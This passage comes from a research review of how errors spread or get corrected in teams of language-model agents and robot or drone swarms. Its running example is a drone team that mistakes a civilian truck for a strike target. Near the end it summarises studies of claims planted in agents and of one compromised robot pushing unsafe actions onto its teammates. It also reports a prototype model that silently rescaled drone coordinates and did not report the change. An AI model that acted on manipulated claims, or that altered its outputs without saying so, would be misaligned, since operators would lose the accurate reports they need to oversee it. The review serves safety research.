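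In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial tests. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all much newer than those in the studies of question answering.

At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs made the same error of calculating the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that encloses them, which is sometimes smaller. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

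Redundancy still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs, and a majority vote among three programs failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group of three failed on 419. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group made, but not those that two or more shared.

Neither experiment shows how to prove that a set of checkers is independent enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the very high reliability life-critical software needs. Independence is easier to test in a drone team with a far higher error rate, because its joint failures would be common enough to count.

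### Four cameras and one model

In most of these experiments, every agent had the same input. The drones capture camera frames from different distances and angles, which could make their errors less alike even if they share a base model. For example, glare might obscure the truck in Drone 2's frame but not in Drone 3's.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) offers a way to estimate the benefit. It divides an agent's error into a part from the source, with variance a, and a part from the agent's reading of the source, with variance b. If all the agents use one source, and their reading errors have the correlation γ, then

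ρ = (a + γb) / (a + b)

If each drone instead has its own view, and problems with one view are unrelated to problems with another, the shared a disappears from the top of the fraction:

ρ = γb / (a + b)

Suppose, for illustration, that the two parts are equally large and γ is 0.68. Five agents that look at the same picture then have a ρ of 0.84 and are equivalent to 1.1 independent agents. With separate views, ρ falls to 0.34 and they are equivalent to 2.1. Separate cameras nearly double the equivalent number of independent agents, but the shared base model still keeps it below three, even with an unlimited number of drones.

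In practice, the four drones' views are not fully independent, because they all show the same truck, with the same shape and paint, usually in the same weather. If the base model confuses the target with trucks of this shape, it may make that mistake from every angle that shows the shape clearly.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) tested neural networks that saw simple three-dimensional digits from different directions. It concluded that designers can't assume the networks' errors are independent, even when the networks receive different data. However, digits are much simpler than vehicles, and the networks were not language models.

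A picture from a new angle also helps little if the model ignores it. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) looked for questions that models answered confidently without using the relevant part of an image. On 11 questions, three independently trained models all gave the same wrong answer in this way. These selected cases show that the problem can occur across models, but not how common it is. A drone's agent might also ignore the relevant part of an image if its instructions said to expect the target in the yard.

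Using different kinds of sensor should make errors more independent than using different camera angles does. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), faults are reasonably independent when sunlight blinds a camera but a radar keeps measuring range. That independence can fail when software delays or freezes the data before combining it, or when poor calibration shifts the measured positions while every sensor appears healthy. Drones running identical software could share such faults. If one base model interprets both the camera picture and the radar data, its errors could also affect both interpretations.

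No published study appears to have measured how strongly language-model agents' errors correlate when their drones view the same vehicle from different places. Researchers could measure this by replaying each drone's recorded frames to its agent, with no messages between agents, and comparing the errors. They could repeat the test with one shared frame, and then with different base models, to separate the effect of the view from that of the model.

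If two agents each have a 10% error rate and their errors are independent, they would both be wrong about 2 of 200 vehicles on average. A correlation of 0.68 between their errors would raise this to about 14, which would be easy to detect. A correlation of 0.18, which makes three checkers twenty times weaker, would raise it only to about 5, so ruling out a correlation that small would take many more vehicles.

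## Do teams of agents amplify errors or correct them?

Agents that share a weakness gain little from exchanging messages, and one persuasive message can mislead them all. But an agent that reads a teammate's report may notice a mistake in it, so messages can remove errors as well as spread them. Published measurements seem to support both views. One widely quoted study reports that teams amplify errors up to 17 times, while another found that errors fell by more than a third as an answer passed through three agents. The two studies counted different things as errors, and neither gave its agents a problem quite like the orchestrator's, which is to judge a sighting without a picture of it.

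### Five ways to organise the same work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising agents. (The first author, Yubin Kim, is not the Kim who compared models' wrong answers on public leaderboards.) The revised study covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and one of these arrangements:

- **Single agent:** one agent does all the work.
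- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate for three rounds, and each reads all the others, as in a mesh.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator directs three agents and reviews their work for up to five rounds, as in a star.
- **Hybrid:** a star in which the workers also exchange some messages directly.

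The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Teams had the same tools, prompts and limit on total reasoning as the single agent, so each team member could reason less than the single agent could.

The table shows the single agent's success rate on each benchmark and how much better or worse the teams did relative to that rate.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
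|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
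| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but this average is a poor guide to any particular task. The ranking of the teams also varied, with independent agents the worst on five benchmarks and the best on the other.

### What the factor of 17.2 measures

Kim and colleagues also give each kind of team an "error amplification" factor, and these are the numbers people quote. The last row below shows each team's failure rate divided by the single agent's rate of 53.4%, calculated from the average success rates.

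| | Independent | Decentralised | Hybrid | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification factor | 17.2 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Average success rate | 37.0% | 47.7% | 45.2% | 46.3% |
| Failures relative to one agent | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues define the factor of 17.2 as a measure of the extra work that arises from coordination failures between agents. They estimated it from execution traces, the records of what each agent wrote and did. It can't mean that independent agents failed 17.2 times as often, because they would then have failed on more than 900% of the tasks. A separate task-level factor compares failure rates, and the researchers put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The ratios in the table are lower still, perhaps because the researchers averaged the results differently.

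Even as a measure of extra work, 17.2 is hard to interpret. The study reports a coordination failure rate of 0% for the independent agents and attributes their high factor to errors that went into the combined answer unchecked. The factor can't describe a cascade, because these agents exchanged no messages.

The second run in the truck example is the closest match, since four drones misidentify the truck separately and the orchestrator collects their reports. But an orchestrator could compare those reports, which the aggregator in the study didn't do. Giacomossi and colleagues' simulated drones go further and vote on what they see. The 17.2 figure is therefore not an argument against having drones inspect a vehicle separately before they share their conclusions.

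The researchers also tested whether the amplification factor predicts success after accounting for other features of a team. On its own, it did not (p = 0.658, where the usual threshold is 0.05). This is weak evidence that errors between agents are unimportant, because the factor has one fixed value per arrangement and the analysis includes only five values. Message density and overhead also have one value per arrangement, so the effects of all three are very hard to separate.

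One interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.022), with higher error amplification associated with lower success particularly on tasks that a single agent already did well. The paper's abstract still lists error amplification among three dominant effects, which is more than the revised analysis supports.

### Fewer factual errors, of certain kinds

The same experiments also contain evidence that agents correct errors. Kim and colleagues found that the three arrangements where agents could check one another's work had a factual error rate 22.7% lower, on average, than a single agent's. The reduction reached 31.4% in financial research, where answers are structured numbers that are easy to verify. Independent agents had a factual error rate 4.6% higher than the single agent's.

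A centralised team thus has an amplification factor of 4.4 but makes fewer factual errors than one agent. This is possible because the team does extra work, some of which is checking.

The researchers sorted the errors into four kinds:

| Kind of error | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory statements | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% | not given |
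| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Missing context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% | not given |
| Failed coordination | none | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

Contradictions and omissions fell most. An agent can find both from the text alone. Numerical errors fell less, and in the hybrid teams they increased as rounding errors passed from agent to agent. Those teams also failed to coordinate far more often than the others, which suggests that extra links between drones can make coordination harder even when every message is true.

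A drone that mistakes a civilian truck for its target may report "target located" and a position. An orchestrator as careful as the one in this study might notice if the drone gave two different positions for the same truck. But it has no way to notice that the truck is civilian, because the report contains no contradiction or missing context, and the position may be exact. The 22.7% reduction is therefore weak evidence about mistakes of perception.

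### Why teams did badly at planning

Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on PlanCraft. Kim and colleagues attribute this to teams using their limited budget on messages, which left less for reasoning about the next step, rather than to cascading errors. To craft a diorite wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful.

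Financial research is easier to divide among agents. One agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news, and the orchestrator combines what they find. A drone mission contains both kinds of work. Four drones can search four sectors at once, but when a drone approaches a vehicle, looks at it and decides what to do next, each step depends on the last. Splitting those steps among several agents could repeat PlanCraft's problem.

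The size of the loss may not carry over to drones. If each drone has its own computer, adding a drone also adds computing power, whereas the teams in the study divided a fixed budget. But drones have limited time, and a vehicle can drive out of view while the agents confer. The study's centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Some of those turns can happen in parallel, so a team need not take four times as long.

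Another result, which Kim and colleagues consider their most reliable, is that adding agents helps less, or does harm, once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. On the two benchmarks they added later, this rule held for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The statistical support is weaker than they suggest, because the term in their analysis that directly tests the rule was no longer significant when they allowed for having only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). Their finding that configurations do better on tasks a single agent does well remained significant, but it is less surprising.

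In tests of newer models on web research, independent teams of GPT-5.2 agents succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 45% for a single agent. With each of two Gemini 3.0 models, independent teams did better than a single agent, by 4 and 2 percentage points. So independent teams, which have the highest amplification factor, don't always succeed less often than a single agent.

### Teams with more than one model

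Agents built on different base models might catch each other's mistakes if their errors differ. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. On average, the seven centralised teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams that used only the stronger model, while the six decentralised teams scored 2 points above that baseline. The researchers attribute this gain largely to the stronger model in each mixture.

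These results are weaker evidence about common-cause failure than they seem. Twelve of the 13 teams combined a stronger and a weaker model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. Replacing a strong agent with a weak one will usually lower a team's score, whether or not the agents' errors coincide. The only team that mixed developers had a Gemini 2.5 Pro orchestrator and GPT-5 workers. It succeeded on 17% of tasks, 20 percentage points below the comparison team. One poor result can't show that mixing developers is a mistake, and the experiment didn't measure whether the two models failed on the same cases.

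Among the mixed teams, centralised ones did better with strong workers and a weak orchestrator than with the roles reversed, by 2 to 5 points in all three comparisons. Fury has the opposite arrangement, with its largest model in the orchestrator and smaller ones on the vehicles. The differences between the mixed teams are too small to settle where the stronger model should go, and the study's figures for one developer are inconsistent. It reports a success rate of 32% for a centralised team of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents in one place and implies 43% in another.

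### A chain in which errors shrank

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) measured how errors changed as an answer moved along a chain of agents. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, on ten topics that included photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a prompt. Each later agent received the prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new version of the answer.

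Software split every answer into claims. It compared each claim with a list of reference facts and also had a language model judge it. This produced a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more unsupported content.

| Chain | Score, first agent | Score, last agent | Accuracy, first agent | Accuracy, last agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
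| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.789 | 0.769 |

Hallucination fell in both kinds of chain, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, and answer quality dropped slightly with each handoff. It seems odd that answers with fewer unsupported claims could be less accurate.

The histories of individual claims help explain it. The researchers matched claims in one answer with claims in the next and sorted the changes:

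| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| A later agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error remained | 21.3% |
| The error became less serious | 19.4% |
| The claim disappeared | 11.4% |
| The error became worse | 7.3% |
| A correct claim was lost or distorted | 3.8% |
| The meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Corrections were much more common than errors that got worse. But an agent can also lower the score by leaving out a doubtful claim without checking whether it is true, and agents drop some correct claims this way.

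Suppose, for example, that drones on a search report 100 sightings, 80 correct and 20 false. A cautious reviewer withdraws 10 of the false ones and 8 of the correct ones. The share of false sightings falls from 20% to about 12%, but the team has also discarded 8 real targets. Whether that is an improvement depends on the mission. A rescue team might prefer to check every false sighting rather than miss a real one, while a team with orders to strike should accept many missed targets to avoid hitting one civilian truck.

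The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 probably also exaggerates how much the agents corrected one another. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for agents in first position, and Llama 3 70B's equals the average for agents in third position, so GPT-5.3 seems to have gone first every time and Llama last. The fall would then reflect the difference between the two models as well as the effect of the chain.

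A further test by Jamshidi and colleagues roughly separates the two. It ran the three models, GPT-5.3, Llama and DeepSeek-V3, in all six possible orders. Chains that ended with Llama had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 had scores of 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it answered first in the main experiment, and averaged 0.332 when it answered last, after reading the other two models' answers. The chain therefore still seems to reduce hallucination, but by about a fifth rather than the headline figure of more than a third.

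The researchers also compared the chain with a single agent that could retrieve documents before answering. The chain had a lower hallucination score (0.272 compared with 0.352), but the agent with documents was more accurate (0.815 compared with 0.769). The agent with documents also beat an agent without them on both measures, so retrieval reduced unsupported claims without the loss of accuracy that came with repeated rewriting.

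### What a list of failures can show

Cemri and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy, MAST, uses traces of runs to classify failures in multi-agent systems into 14 modes. Its reported agreement score is 0.88, where 1 means that raters always classify a failure in the same way. Kim and colleagues, who built their own analysis on MAST, describe three broad groups: specification failures, misalignment between agents and verification failures.

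The truck mission could fail in all three ways at once. The orchestrator might leave out of its instructions what distinguishes the target from similar trucks, which would be a specification failure. The agents would be misaligned if Drone 3 took the order to keep the target in view as confirmation that someone had already checked the truck, while the orchestrator was waiting for Drone 3 to check it. If no agent is assigned to compare the truck with the original description, the team also has a verification failure.

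Such a taxonomy helps an investigator look beyond the agent that made the first mistake, but it can't show whether teams correct more errors than they spread, because a corrected error may leave no failure to classify. When Drone 3 notices the wrong markings and the orchestrator cancels the order, for example, the mission continues.

### Why the results differ

Reid and colleagues advise organisations to ask whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and to look for agreement between several kinds of evidence. Comparing the designs of the studies here shows that they agree more than their headline findings do. This comparison should include Xie and colleagues' experiments, in which a planted claim reached nearly every agent.

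| Study | Source of the error | What a receiving agent could check against | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, main experiments | Planted in an agent's instructions | Mostly other agents' work | Agents that repeated the claim |
| Kim and colleagues | The agents' own work | Tools, documents and feedback from the task | Completed tasks, factual errors, extra work |
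| Jamshidi and colleagues, main experiment | The agents' own answers | Knowledge from training | Unsupported claims in each answer |

The source of an error matters because a planted claim comes from an instruction, unlike a spontaneous mistake. Jamshidi's study of collective hallucination offers the most direct comparison because it included both kinds of error in one system. Planted errors spread, while unplanted ones declined slightly.

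Spontaneous errors are easier to correct only if the next agent is unlikely to make the same mistake. The chains that Jamshidi and colleagues tested passed each answer to a model from a different developer, which may have helped the agents correct errors. A drone team whose agents all run on the same base model would not have that advantage.

**The evidence available to the receiver** probably explains more. Agents corrected financial figures when they could consult filings, and they corrected statements about photosynthesis when their training had covered the subject. Even among the ten general topics, the average hallucination score ranged from 0.265 for photosynthesis to 0.487 for black holes. A model's training data doesn't include what is parked in a particular yard today. Without a picture, the orchestrator can't check a sighting any better than the reviewers in Xie and colleagues'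 experiments could check the planted claim.

The receiving agent's job also differs between the studies. Later agents in the chains had to produce a better answer, and the centralised orchestrators had to review their workers' output. But an agent ordered to "keep the target in view" can follow the order exactly without considering whether the truck is the target.

The same team can look better or worse depending on which outcome researchers measure. Suppose Drone 2's agent reports ten vehicles, and the orchestrator corrects three minor mistakes in its descriptions but accepts the false identification of the truck. The average number of errors per report falls, but coverage of the false claim still reaches 100% if all the other drones act on it. Researchers could therefore correctly report error correction if they counted errors, or a cascade if they tracked the false claim.

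### Which conditions a drone team would meet

The imagined team doesn't match any one of these experiments, because its agents are in different positions. Drone 2's mistake is spontaneous, like the mistakes in the studies that found correction. The orchestrator has no independent evidence about the report it receives, so its situation is closer to the experiments where claims spread. Drone 3 could check the claim with its camera, but it receives the claim as part of an order from the orchestrator.

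Teams of agents will therefore probably correct some errors and miss others. They should catch inconsistent positions, missing details and some faulty arithmetic, because they can find these in the text. They are less likely to catch a clear, confidently worded report about the wrong truck. Drone 3 has the best chance of catching that error, provided that it is instructed to identify the vehicle and its model doesn't share Drone 2's weakness.

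More discussion between the agents might not improve those odds. In the trials by Kim and colleagues, success levelled off at about 0.4 messages per turn. The hybrid teams took the most turns and had the highest overhead, but did no better than the centralised ones. A closer look at the truck would give the drones evidence that they couldn't get from another round of messages.

All of this evidence comes from tasks that agents perform through text and software tools. Unlike web pages and financial filings, the objects that drones and other vehicles observe can move while a team debates and can look different in shadow. Kim and colleagues say their findings still need to be tested in robotic control, among other settings.

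## What has been observed on robots and drones?

Researchers have tested language-model agents on several kinds of robot teams, mostly in simulation. They record how often a team completes its mission and why it fails, but rarely trace a mistake from one agent to the next. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how mistakes begin than of how far they spread.

There have been few real flights. Park and colleagues flew two drones, an indoor flocking experiment used up to five, and public accounts of Scout AI's Fury describe one successful strike. Nearly all the mistakes in these studies were spontaneous. The few experiments that deliberately introduced false information were run in simulation.

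### Agents that gathered at the centre

*Flocking* is movement in which each member of a group stays close to its neighbours without hitting them. Programmers have produced it with simple rules since the 1980s. Li, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges Faced by Large Language Models in Solving Multi-Agent Flocking*, tested whether language models could do it without those rules. Each simulated agent had its own copy of GPT-3.5-Turbo. In every round, the model received its agent's position, the other agents' positions, the required shape and the minimum spacing, then chose where the agent should move.

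When five agents had to form a circle, nearly 60% of the tests failed because the agents gathered at one point. Judging by its written reasoning, one agent went there because it took the order to form a circle as an order to move to a point equally far from all the others, which is the circle's centre. The other agents reasoned in much the same way.

The agents failed at simpler tasks too. Three agents also gathered together, and two agents told to stay 10 units apart sometimes met and sometimes drifted away from each other. In one test, an agent 34 units from a stationary partner placed it on the wrong side, perhaps because the model overlooked a minus sign.

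The failed circles look like common-cause failures. The agents ran on the same model, had the same instructions and misunderstood them in the same way. They exchanged no claims, and the positions they received were correct.

These results are weak evidence about current models. About 80% of the additional tests with GPT-4-Turbo failed because its output did not follow the required format. A later experiment from the same laboratory showed that more recent models can do the geometry.

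### LLM-Flock's consensus step

Li and Zhou (2025), in *LLM-Flock*, let the robots exchange plans. The method works as follows:

1. Each robot's language model writes a plan that gives a position for every robot in the team.
2. Each robot broadcasts its plan and an *influence* score to the robots within radio range.
3. A robot looks at its highest-scoring neighbour. If that neighbour's score is higher than its own and their plans differ, the robot replaces its plan with the neighbour's.
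4. The robot takes the nearest free position in the plan, and its language model chooses the next step towards it.
5. Software checks the proposed steps for collisions before anyone moves.

The team repeats steps 2 to 5 as it moves. The influence of robot i is the number of its neighbours divided by the size of the team:

Iᵢ = |Nᵢ| / N

In simulation, Li and Zhou tested how well five models could guide up to ten robots into triangles, squares and circles, with ten trials of each combination. The robots settled into stable formations with every model. They consistently reached the exact shape with GPT-5, but were slower and less accurate with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Qwen-Max and Llama 3.1. When GPT-5 robots followed their own plans without the consensus step, they bunched together or scattered.

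The consensus step makes the plans agree but does not make them correct. Two robots can each plan a perfect triangle but at different angles. Either plan would work if every robot followed it, but a mixture of the two would not.

**A confident neighbour with a wrong plan** would gain nothing from its confidence, because the rule doesn't take into account how confident a robot is or whether its plan is correct. Suppose robot A has misread the centre and planned a well-spaced circle in the wrong place. A is in range of B, C and D, and D is also in range of E, so A has an influence of 0.6, D has 0.4 and the other three have 0.2. B, C and D adopt A's plan in one exchange, and E gets it from D in the next. The share of robots with the wrong plan rises from 20% to 80%, then to 100%.

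If E had made the mistake instead, it would have dropped its plan in the first exchange and no other robot would have copied it. The transmission probability is 1 from a better-connected robot to a worse-connected one and 0 in the other direction, so whether the team spreads or discards an error depends on where the mistaken robot is.

The later steps offer little protection. Each robot's standing instructions contain the correct centre, so its language model might detect the conflict when it chooses a step. But the prompt also gives the adopted position as the robot's final destination. The collision check wouldn't help, because the robots can be safely spaced around a circle in the wrong place.

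Tied scores could also preserve an error. If every robot is in range of every other, all the scores are equal, and under the published rule no robot changes its plan. A wrong plan that some robots still hold at that point can persist alongside the right one. Li and Zhou did not deliberately introduce a wrong plan, so all of this is inferred from their rule rather than observed.

In the truck mission, the number of neighbours would be a poor guide to which drone's report to trust, because a drone that has left the group to look more closely at the truck may have the best view and the fewest neighbours.

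The collision check prevented collisions much more reliably than the models' own judgement. In circles of ten simulated robots, when only the prompt told the robots to avoid one another, collisions occurred in 4 of 10 trials with GPT-5, 4 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 6 with DeepSeek-R1. When software checked each step and asked the model for another if the step was unsafe, no collisions occurred in 30 trials. If the model still had no safe step after three further attempts, the robot stayed where it was. With only 30 trials, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 10%.

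Li and Zhou also flew three to five small Crazyflie drones indoors, using a motion-capture system to track their positions, and the drones formed the required shapes. The demonstration left out GPT-5's response time, which can exceed 10 seconds per step. The flights therefore show that real drones can follow the plans, but not that agents could coordinate this way at normal flying speed.

### One model and ten drones

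The single-agent system in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, which its researchers call the Web-of-Drones, has one model command ten simulated drones. The researchers ran six models ten times on each of four missions:

- **Coverage with a planner:** observe a rectangle of 400 by 300 metres, using a tool that calculates where each drone should go.
- **Coverage without a planner:** do the same, but work out the positions from the geometry.
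- **Formation:** form a star with drones 5 metres apart. The researchers sent each drone to a distant place in the star so that paths were likely to cross.
- **Irrigation:** collect readings from four ground sensors and turn on the water if the average humidity is too low or the temperature too high.

The table shows the success rates of five of the models.

| Model | Coverage with planner | Coverage without planner | Formation | Irrigation |
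|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The smallest model, Qwen3 8B, succeeded in 20% of the formation runs and rarely or never in the others.

The two coverage missions had different standards for success, so GPT-5.2's scores don't show that it flew better without the planner. With the planner, every drone had to reach its assigned place, land and switch off its motors. Without it, the mission succeeded if at least one drone took off and later landed inside the rectangle and no drones collided. With the planner, GPT-5.2 often got the drones to their places but didn't finish the landing.

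Other failures had different causes. In the formation runs, GPT-5.2 had three collisions and GLM 4.7 had two, while Qwen3 8B had many more. With Grok and Claude, the drones rarely collided but never completed the mission, mostly because the models planned badly or didn't shut the drones down.

The irrigation mission is the most relevant to the truck example, because the models had to apply a simple rule to evidence they had already collected. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 obtained every reading in 90% of runs but made the correct decision in only 40%. GPT-5.2 tended to turn on the water when it wasn't needed, and DeepSeek tended to leave it off when it was. Irrigation was needed in about half of the runs, so random guessing would have done about as well. GLM 4.7 applied the rule correctly every time, but the other two models' results show that an agent can have correct sensor data in its context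 and still make the wrong decision.

### An orchestrator and its scouts

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to the imagined team. An operator writes one sentence, such as a request to check some houses because one might be on fire. A ground-station agent marks places to inspect on an old aerial map, and ordinary software divides them into routes. Each drone has its own agent, which runs a small vision model on camera frames taken along the route and reports the frames that probably show the incident.

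The researchers tested one to five simulated drones, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol or Qwen3.8-Max as the ground-station model. The drones flew over satellite images into which the researchers had inserted fires, oil slicks and vehicle collisions. The drones located the incident in 244 of 255 missions (95.7%). In the tests that compared models, which used three drones, they found every wildfire and oil spill, 86 of 90 building fires and 11 of 15 vehicle collisions.

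Five of the 11 failures began at the ground station, where the model didn't mark any location near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident, but its vision model didn't report the incident. Both kinds of failure can happen without a false message from another agent.

The success rate also leaves out false alarms, because a mission counted as successful if even one reported frame was correct. A typical mission produced 37 reported frames. The median share of those frames that showed the incident ranged from 57% for wildfires to 95% for oil spills. A team with this record searching for one particular truck might find it but also report several wrong ones.

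Those false alarms could not redirect the other drones, because a single tool call set the routes and simulated the entire flight. If Drone 2 had reported the wrong vehicle, Drone 3 would have stayed on its own route. The low failure rate is therefore no evidence that a team would resist a false report if its orchestrator could retask drones in flight.

In an earlier prototype, the ground-station model wrote the code for the routes itself. One model rescaled the coordinates before sending them to the drones and didn't report the change, which shifted every drone's route. The error reached the drones directly through the coordinates, without passing through another agent's reasoning. Sautenkov and colleagues moved the calculation into fixed software, but they don't report how often the mistake had occurred.

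The test conditions were favourable in other ways. The simulation had no wind, obstacles or battery limits, and the researchers set the thresholds for reporting a frame on the same maps they used for the tests.

### Robots that needed each other

A team can also fail even when no agent makes a false claim, because one robot's task depends on another's. *SayCoNav* (Rajvanshi, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) simulated three robots searching 50 houses for three objects each. One robot was fast, one had an arm that could open things, and one had a high-resolution camera. A language model running for one randomly chosen robot wrote the strategy for all three, and each robot then planned its own steps and shared its progress.

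The team found all three objects in 90% of the houses. Most failures involved a tiny object in a closed container, such as a pencil in a box or a small egg deep inside a fridge. The robot with the arm had to open the container while the robot with the camera looked inside, and the language model handled this close cooperation badly. A single robot with all three skills succeeded in 96% of the houses.

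Three specialised robots that did not coordinate also succeeded in 90% of searches, but took an average of 537 seconds, compared with 299 for the robots that shared a strategy. The shared strategy therefore made the search faster but did not solve the problem of dependent roles. Both language models tested with SayCoNav were small and are now old, and newer ones may cooperate better.

A military team would face a similar problem if a ground robot had to open a shed while a drone looked for the truck inside. If the drone looked before the shed was open, it might report "no target in the shed", and its teammates could accept this false report and search elsewhere. Rajvanshi and colleagues don't report whether looking too early caused any of their failures.

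### Deliberately false information

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in simulation that influence over one robot can reach its teammates through ordinary coordination messages (*Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*). Such results can't be used to estimate how often an accidental error would spread, because accidental errors aren't designed to spread.

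Khalid and Min (2026), in *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems*, study what happens after a central language-model planner accepts a false claim. In their simulated warehouse, robots carry goods between fixed points, and conventional software plans their paths. The false claim is a report that certain floor cells are blocked.

The false report was deliberate, but Khalid and Min list operator error as another possible cause. The physical consequences would be much the same whatever the source. However, the experiment begins after the planner has accepted the report, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a planner is to believe a teammate's honest mistake.

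Errors in their warehouse can also spread through the planning software, a route that text-only teams lack. The software keeps a table of which robot will occupy which cell at each moment. When one robot detours around the supposed obstacle, it reserves the cells along its new path. If another robot needed those cells, it must wait or change course, even if its own path never touched the area in the claim. Khalid and Min call the resulting changes across the fleet a *behavioral cascade*.

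### How vehicles differ from text agents

Drones compete for space, as the warehouse robots do. Han and colleagues list a minimum distance between aircraft, restricted airspace and battery life among the limits on every route. If the orchestrator sends Drone 1 to the civilian truck, Drone 4 may have to move out of the way even if it hasn't adopted the claim that the truck is the target. A count of the agents that adopted the claim would not capture the time Drone 4 lost.

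Right-of-way rules can make this worse. In LLM-Flock, the robot farther from its goal has priority when two paths conflict. A robot mistakenly heading for a distant position would therefore have priority over one already close to the correct place.

**A correct report can become outdated before another agent acts on it.** A truck travelling at 10 metres per second moves 100 metres during a 10-second model response, whereas a historical date in a text task stays correct while agents discuss it. If Drone 2 correctly reports the target's position, but a different truck is there when Drone 3 arrives 10 seconds later, Drone 3 may identify the wrong vehicle even though every message was accurate when it was sent.

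Replacing a doubtful report with older data can also make results worse. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) tested software that screened sensor reports before a language model used them to schedule drones' visits to ground sensors. When the software rejected a report, it used the last one it had accepted. This raised the cumulative cost by 79% with one detector and 74% with another, compared with an unprotected system.

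**Message loss can stop a false report from spreading, but it can just as easily stop a correction.** If each link independently loses one message in five and the orchestrator sends a cancellation once to three drones, at least one drone will miss it 49% of the time. Radio systems can resend messages until the receiver confirms them, but this takes time and doesn't help while the connection is down.

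Partial views make contradictions harder to recognise than in a text task, where two documents that give different dates can't both be right. If Drone 2 reports a truck in the yard and Drone 3 reports an empty yard, both may be accurately reporting what they see, because a wall could hide the truck from Drone 3. An orchestrator that dismisses the disagreement for this reason might also dismiss a correct objection. The warehouse robots also have partial views, since each can observe only cells that are close enough and in its line of sight.

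The survey of multi-robot systems by Li and colleagues adds that text benchmarks usually treat every action as successful. A robot may fail to reach its destination or lack the equipment to carry out an order. In SayCoNav, success fell from 90% to 84% when the agents stopped receiving feedback on whether their last steps had worked. It fell to 78% when they also lost the summary of their progress.

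Li and colleagues conclude that success rates on text benchmarks poorly predict how robot teams will perform. In one of their examples, GPT-4 planned paths well on an empty grid but solved only 20% of problems with eight agents in a room and none in a maze. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so this gap may have changed.

### Evidence from the agent's own sensors

Vehicles also have an advantage over text agents, because they can check a claim by going to the place and looking. In Khalid and Min's simulation, when a robot scans a free cell that the map marks as blocked, the software removes the false obstacle. One robot can thus correct the map for the whole team. But the simulated scans are always right, and ordinary code applies them to the map. A drone's agent has to interpret an imperfect picture and then act on its interpretation even when that contradicts an order.

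*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models household tasks and a written description of the room. In some cases, the room contained none of the objects the task required, so the correct response was to produce no plan. Many models planned to use the missing objects anyway.

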